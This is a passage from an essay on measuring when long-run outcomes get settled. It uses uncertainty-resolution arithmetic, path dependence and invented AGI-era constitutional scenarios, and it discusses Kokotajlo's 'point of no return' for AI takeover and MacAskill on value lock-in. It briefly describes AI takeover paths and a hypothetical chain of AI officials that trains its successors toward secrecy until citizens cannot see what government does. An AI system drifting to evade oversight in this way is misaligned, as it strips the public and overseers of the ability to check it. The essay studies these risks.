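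Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The same arithmetic applies to two countries that must both ratify a charter for it to pass, each with an even chance of doing so. The charter's probability of passing starts at 0.25, with an uncertainty of 3/16. The first country's decision moves the forecast up to 0.5 or down to 0, a squared change of 1/16 either way. The second country's decision matters only if the first ratified, which has a probability of one half. It then moves the forecast by 0.5, a squared change of 1/4, so its expected squared change is 1/8, or 2/16. On average, the first decision therefore resolves a third of the uncertainty and the second resolves two thirds.

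The measure also ranks the drift and the ceremony more sensibly, although we have to specify what else could have happened. Suppose the twenty years of drift could have either raised the alliance's chances from 0.1 to 0.55 or reduced them to zero. The initial forecast of 0.1 is then rational only if the chance of reaching 0.55 is 2 in 11. Suppose also that the ceremony could have gone well, raising the probability to 0.6, or badly, lowering it to 0.5. The drift then resolves 50% of the initial uncertainty, the ceremony resolves 0.5%, and the thirty years after the ceremony resolve the remaining 49.5%.

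Unlike criticalness scores, these shares add up consistently, so the twelve monthly shares in a year always sum to the share for that year, and a long period gets no penalty for its length.

The shares describe what the observer expects at the outset, and a single history can look quite different. Suppose a company runs a country's payment system, and its control becomes permanent unless parliament revokes it within twenty years. Each year parliament has about a 3.4% chance of doing so, which gives the company an even chance of keeping control. At the outset, the observer expects each year to resolve a similar share of the uncertainty, from about 3.5% in the first year to about 6.8% in the last. But if parliament never acts, the forecast that the company will keep control rises from 0.5 to 1 in small steps, and the squared changes add up to only 0.013, about a twentieth of the expected 0.25.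 The histories in which parliament revokes control contain a sudden, large change, which raises the average to 0.25. Someone looking back at the company's success might conclude that nothing had ever been at stake, even though there had been a real chance of revocation every year.

Real forecasts are also imperfect evidence of when an outcome was settled. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the predictions moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. A month in which forecasters changed their minds a lot may therefore have settled less than it seemed to. Prices on a large sports betting market came much closer to moving by the justified amount, once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

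### When early steps matter most

Drift can settle things unevenly. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) illustrates path dependence with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour, then repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be anything from nearly all red to nearly all black. Yet in any one trial the proportions soon settle down, because later draws contribute "only minutely".

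The second measure shows how quickly this happens. Augenblick and Rabin extend their result from yes-or-no outcomes to quantities such as the final share of red balls, replacing p(1 − p) with the variance. At the start, every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the variance is 1/12. After n draws, the best forecast of the final share is the current share, which is equally likely to be 1/(n + 2), 2/(n + 2), and so on up to (n + 1)/(n + 2). These possible forecasts have a variance of n/(n + 2) times 1/12, so on average 2/(n + 2) of the original variance remains.

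The first draw resolves a third of the uncertainty and the second a sixth, so half is resolved after two draws. After eighteen draws, 90% is resolved, and the hundredth draw resolves about 0.02%. All the draws follow the same rule, and a spectator could not tell from the first two that they mattered so much more than later ones.

Suppose a hundred ministries choose, one after another, between two AI suppliers, Red and Blue. If they follow the urn's rule, each ministry is more likely to choose the supplier that more ministries already use. The first two choices then settle about half of the uncertainty about how the hundred will divide, and the first eighteen settle more than 90%. If each ministry instead tosses a coin, each choice settles exactly 1% of the uncertainty, so it takes fifty choices to settle half. Both cases are drift, but only the first has an early decisive period.

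The answer also depends on which outcome we ask about. Suppose the urn can hold any number of balls, and we only want to know whether red will end up in the majority. The first two draws resolve 37.5% of that uncertainty, and the first eighteen resolve about 74%. Reaching 90% takes roughly 125 draws, because a close contest can stay open long after the approximate shares have settled. The urn can settle at any mix, but Pierson argues that many political processes probably have just two stable outcomes. If whichever supplier is ahead eventually takes the whole market, the majority is the relevant outcome to measure.

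### Who could have changed the result

An event can resolve uncertainty without causing anything. The urn's draws follow the same probabilities as tosses of a biased coin whose bias someone secretly picked at random beforehand, so an observer who sees only the sequence of results cannot tell the two apart. The early draws from the urn help to cause the final mix, while the early tosses of the coin only reveal a bias that was there from the start. Similarly, the first ministries to choose Red may persuade the others to follow, or they may only be the first to discover that Red is cheaper. Blocking their contracts could change the result in the first case but would hardly matter in the second.

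An event can also be essential yet resolve almost no uncertainty. García-Montoya and Mahoney's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* defines a critical event as both causally important and contingent, meaning unexpected. If everyone is sure that the last country needed to bring a charter into force will ratify it, the vote barely changes anyone's forecast. The charter still could not take effect without that vote, and the country's legislators have the power to stop it.

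Pierson's urn also leaves out power. Capoccia and Kelemen criticise a similar model, in which drivers on an island choose a side of the road until one side happens to get far enough ahead that everyone adopts it. In much of Europe, rulers chose the side. Paris introduced a rule to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it from Spain to Poland. A supplier might likewise win the first ministries because a president told the ministries to choose it. Their choices could then match a random sequence of draws from the urn, even though one person had made them all.

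A rise in an outcome's probability does not show what kind of influence caused it. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which bring about a particular result while those constraints are loose. The arrival of AGI might make several constitutional orders possible, and a later decision about who commands the machines might then select one of them. Either event could raise the probability of the eventual outcome.

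Finding out who had a choice takes historical research, which no formula can replace. Capoccia recommends identifying the main decision-makers, the options actually available to them, how close they came to choosing differently, and what would probably have followed. Turner did this for January 1933, when about a dozen of the millions of Germans who lived through the decisive month could have changed how it ended. For everyone else, the point of no return may have come earlier. The invented one-month convention would score 1.95 whether forty delegations or only the host government could have changed its text. If the probabilities were the same, it would also resolve the same share of the uncertainty in both cases.

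## Where the decisive moment falls under each possibility

We can't tell when a new constitutional order was decided without knowing what kind of process produced it. A convention of equals, a ceremony staged by a winner and a slow build-up of contracts could all leave the same people in charge, but the decisive choices would come at different times. Each of the five invented cases below has a short story followed by the question of when the matter was settled.

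### A founding among equals

Three alliances develop AGI within weeks of one another, and none could defeat the other two. They hold a two-month convention on who may settle other star systems. One wants the systems to go to whoever reaches them first, another wants to auction them, and the third wants to give every person alive an equal share.

MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, so the effects of this choice could last just as long. Allocating them first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when the ships left, and auctioning them would favour the richest. The ships could leave soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to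 every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies.

When the convention opens, a well-informed observer gives each of the three plans a one-in-three chance. When it ends two months later, she gives the winning plan 95% and the others 2.5% each. The convention has resolved about 86% of the uncertainty over any one plan, so the decisive moment falls within those two months.

The decisive moment may even fall on a single day. In Philadelphia, the convention nearly broke up over whether large and small states should have equal votes in the Senate. On 16 July 1787, two months before the signing, five states voted for equality and four against, while the Massachusetts delegates split evenly. Every state still has two senators, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. The small states could win because each state had one vote at the convention, a rule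 the delegates had copied from Congress.

### A founding that ratifies power already gained

In one scenario, a country is a year ahead of all its rivals in AI, and their armies depend on its satellites. It invites forty governments to a convention, supplies the draft and keeps a veto. The delegates rewrite the preamble and move a few deadlines. The observer gave the host's plan an 88% chance before the convention opened and gives it 92% after the signing, so the convention settled very little.

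If the host would have got its way whoever attended, the decisive moment came when its rivals lost the power to refuse. If other delegates could have changed the text, it came when the host chose whom to invite and set the voting rules. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting rule for the UN Security Council at Yalta in February 1945. They also agreed to invite countries that declared war on the Axis by 1 March, and Turkey did so on 23 February. Smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference but could not remove it.

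The decisive moment could fall even earlier. MacAskill notes that people who live before a lock-in can be very influential by shaping the values of those alive when it happens. A professor who taught the host's president thirty years earlier might have affected the charter more than any of the forty delegations, though she could hardly have known it.

### Drift that reinforces itself

A government hands routine decisions to AI officials, and each version helps train the next. The first version has a slight preference for keeping documents secret, which it learned from a few hundred examples a contractor wrote in a hurry. It selects training examples that fit this preference, so the preference is stronger in the next version. Six versions later, citizens can hardly find out what their government does.

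Early steps matter most here, as in Pierson's urn. In the first year, someone could have fixed the problem by rewriting the contractor's examples. Nobody tried, because nobody thought of those examples as part of the constitution.

The Forethought essay describes the same process on a larger scale. After AGI, people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their own children. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones think differently. If moral progress works the same way, the first people able to design their successors might end it by building in the views of their day, even if no dictator forced them to.

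### Drift that does not reinforce itself

Thirty provinces each decide every year how much of their police work to give to AI. They do not copy one another, and they can easily switch back. Because they keep reconsidering, the effect of any year's choices shrinks by a tenth each year. It halves in under seven years, and only about half of one per cent is left after fifty. No year is decisive, and knowing this year's choices would barely help anyone predict the distant future.

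Many people think all of history works like this, and so doubt that anyone can influence the far future except by preventing extinction. MacAskill answers in the Forethought essay that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always ends up in one slot. In the past, leaders lost control of the future partly because they died. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, and then fill the Soviet leadership, police and army with copies.

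If AGI made it possible for leaders to stop dying, drift that had no decisive moment could acquire one. Whoever held power at that point might keep it for good, even if earlier generations had treated the office as temporary and given little thought to who held it.

### A founding whose text erodes

Twelve countries adopt a charter that forbids any single commander from controlling all their military AI. In the eighth year, their joint court allows a single command during exercises. In the fifteenth year, an exercise lasts eleven months, and by the end no country can run its forces alone. Ten years later one general commands everything, and nobody has changed a word of the charter. This founding passed all four tests, but the question of command was settled during that exercise.

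The founding might still matter later. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but Southern states evaded it with poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. An observer in 1910 could reasonably have called the amendment a dead letter, yet Congress used it as the legal basis for the Voting Rights Act of 1965. A text can regain its effect in this way only if someone later has the power to enforce it, and in the invented case the general has all the machines.

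### The point of no return

In most of these cases, the time to act came before the event that people would remember. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to reduce the danger from AI should plan around the "point of no return", when they will lose the ability to reduce that danger significantly, rather than the date when AI will control the world. That point might come years before AI starts to transform the economy.

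Kokotajlo gives three ways it could already be too late while people still appear to be in charge. In one, a laboratory has built a superhuman AGI that it doesn't know how to align. The laboratory keeps it contained, but rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians cannot slow them down. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments cannot take a warning seriously.

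A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post agreed that people have to act before a disaster, but objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, a falling one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can absorb 19.6 units can stop it only during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it only during the first four. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing how strong the net is.

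The commenter also doubted that people lose their influence over AI at any identifiable point. On this view, they lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside all his other work to focus on alignment.

Kokotajlo agreed with the substance of this in his reply. He said that he had defined the point of no return for a "we", a group with some influence at present, and that he measures the loss against the influence that group has now. So even if the group had much more influence five years ago, its point of no return comes when it loses most of what it still has. He was also willing to call the idea a toy model. His original post had allowed that control might slip away over several years, and that this might already have begun.

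Kokotajlo's practical advice survives the objection, as long as planners specify who would act and with what means. If correcting the secretive AI officials in the earlier example costs $2 million in the first year and twice as much each year after that, a charity with $10 million can still afford the correction in the third year, at $8 million, but not in the fourth. A government willing to spend $500 million can afford it through the eighth. An outside observer who called either date the point of no return for everyone would mislead people.

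A single decisive date fits a founding among equals better, because most delegates lose their influence when they sign, though outsiders may lose theirs when the meeting closes its doors. The thirty provinces have no such date, since a campaigner who could change this year's choices could probably change next year's too.

### How long a hinge can last

Parfit thought that the hinge of history would last for the next few centuries, which is long enough for several foundings and a great deal of drift. MacAskill asked only about people alive today, because he wanted to know whether they should spend their resources or save them. He argued that it hardly matters for this decision whether the most influential time is a hundred or a thousand years away, since either would be a reason to save. He also said that if AI will lock in humanity's values, almost everything important happens within a few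 decades or a century, which is "essentially a single point in time" compared with the whole future.

MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes that humanity goes on to settle the galaxy. Mogensen points out that if we knew this version to be true, reducing the risk of extinction would therefore not be urgent. He adds that anyone deciding whether to save needs to compare people today only with those who come later. His reply does not require a hinge to be short.

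It may be better to do without the concept of a hinge. *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025) assesses six definitions and adds a seventh. It asks whether each gives human choices a central place, helps people decide what to do, and has implications for how they use resources. None fully meets all three criteria. The paper concludes that strong action on existing risks doesn't require the present to be the most critical time in history, and recommends focusing on specific risks and decisions. That advice also suits the thirty provinces, whose yearly choices affect millions of people even though no single choice is a hinge.

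MacAskill later estimated, in the Forethought essay, that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. That estimate is compatible with a long hinge. Extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of the fall, so more than a sixth of today's variance depends on matters such as who gains power and which institutions they build.

Two thirds would remain to be settled after this century. If that were settled evenly over the following 10,000 years, an average year this century would settle about 67 times as much as a later one. But if a single convention in the 2120s settled most of it, that convention would matter more than our whole century.

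The estimate also fits two different situations. In one, this century settles about a third of the matter whatever happens, which leaves people in 2100 with plenty to influence. In the other, there is a one in three chance that this century settles everything, and otherwise it settles nothing. Anyone who saved for the twenty-second century would then have a one in three chance of being too late to change anything.

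### Acting now or waiting

Someone who expects a founding might decide to save for it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A settlement of the long-run future will come.
2. People will recognise it in time to act.
3. Money, knowledge or standing saved until then will still count.

Waiting can bring large gains over long periods. MacAskill calculates that money invested at 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold in two centuries. If the world economy grew at 4% a year, the fund's share of it would grow sevenfold. But over ten years, the same rates would produce only 63% more money and a 10% larger share.

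Better knowledge can add to this. In MacAskill's example, someone with a 60% chance of using resources well could pass them to someone with an 80% chance. If good is proportional to money spent, a fund that grew for ten years and then went to the second person would do about 2.2 times as much good as the first person spending it now. Suppose the fund achieves nothing when any premise fails. Waiting is then better only if the chance that all three hold is above about 46%. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the combined chance is 51% and waiting is slightly better. If each has a 75% chance, the combined chance is 42% and it is better to spend now.

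The premise that a settlement will come has some support. The Forethought essay cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. MacAskill adds that leaders in an intelligence explosion would have strong reasons to secure their power, at first perhaps to guard against real dangers such as easily made biological weapons. This makes a settlement likely, but not necessarily a founding. People saving their money for a convention might leave it unspent while drift settled the constitutional order. If drift never reinforced itself, no settlement would come, though money spent in any year could still have some temporary effect.

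People are most likely to recognise the decisive moment in time when equals meet in public, because newspapers report the talks while the result is still open. If a convention ratifies existing power, people would recognise the event just as well, but too late. In self-reinforcing drift, the evidence becomes clear only after the early steps have largely settled the outcome. Where a charter erodes, its supporters may recognise the founding but use all their resources on it and have none left to defend the text fifteen years later.

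Saved money may not help much at the decisive moment. Delegates at a month-long convention could not use a sudden donation to train lawyers or test a draft in time. The cost of correcting drift can also grow faster than investments. In five years, $10 million invested at 5% becomes about $12.8 million, while the cost of correcting the secretive officials rises from $2 million to $64 million. MacAskill says that rapid technological change can make reliable long-term plans impossible. Knowledge of how earlier conventions handled vetoes or deadlocks should keep its value better. Standing, meaning the trust that gets someone invited, can be very valuable at a founding, but only while participants are still being chosen.

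MacAskill's broader argument for waiting is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge and should keep growing. Mogensen replies that this trend covers only what people can achieve by spending directly, and that the good they can do by investing may have grown just as fast. If the two had always been equal, the trend would give no reason to prefer spending or investing today.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest before a founding among equals and weakest during self-reinforcing drift. Since nobody yet knows which to expect, the safest preparations would help in both cases. Lawyers could draft clauses on the command of automated armies now, and governments could train the negotiators who would need them. Agencies could also practise switching AI suppliers once a year, which would slow drift immediately and leave governments freer to refuse a bad charter later.

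### Signs that distinguish the patterns

An observer could look for evidence of each pattern while it is under way.

| Pattern | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding among equals | Delegations reject drafts and could manage without a deal | One side could simply wait and win |
| Founding that ratifies power | The final text closely follows the host's first draft | Weaker parties win changes that cost the host something |
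| Self-reinforcing drift | New users give other people's use as their reason, and switching takes longer each year | Late entrants still win customers |
| Drift without reinforcement | Agencies switch in both directions at a steady cost | Reversals become rare |
| Erosion of a charter | Temporary exceptions keep being renewed, and breaches bring no penalty | Courts or member states reverse an exception |

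The two kinds of drift are hard to tell apart early on, when the difference matters most. Suppose eight of the first ten ministries to buy an AI system choose the same supplier. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if each ministry had tossed a coin, and about 55% of the time if they had followed the urn's rule. The result therefore favours reinforcement, which makes such a split about five times as likely. But a lower price could produce the same split, so an observer should also check whether later buyers would have chosen differently if the earlier ones had.

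Foundings are easier to test, because forecasters can record their predictions before the delegates meet. They could estimate the chance that one government will command most of the world's military AI in 2060, first when the host issues invitations, then when the talks open, and again after the signing. If the forecast changes mainly between the last two estimates, the delegates probably had a real choice. If it has barely changed since the invitations, anyone who still wants to change the result should find out what gave the host its lead and whether rivals can still take it away.
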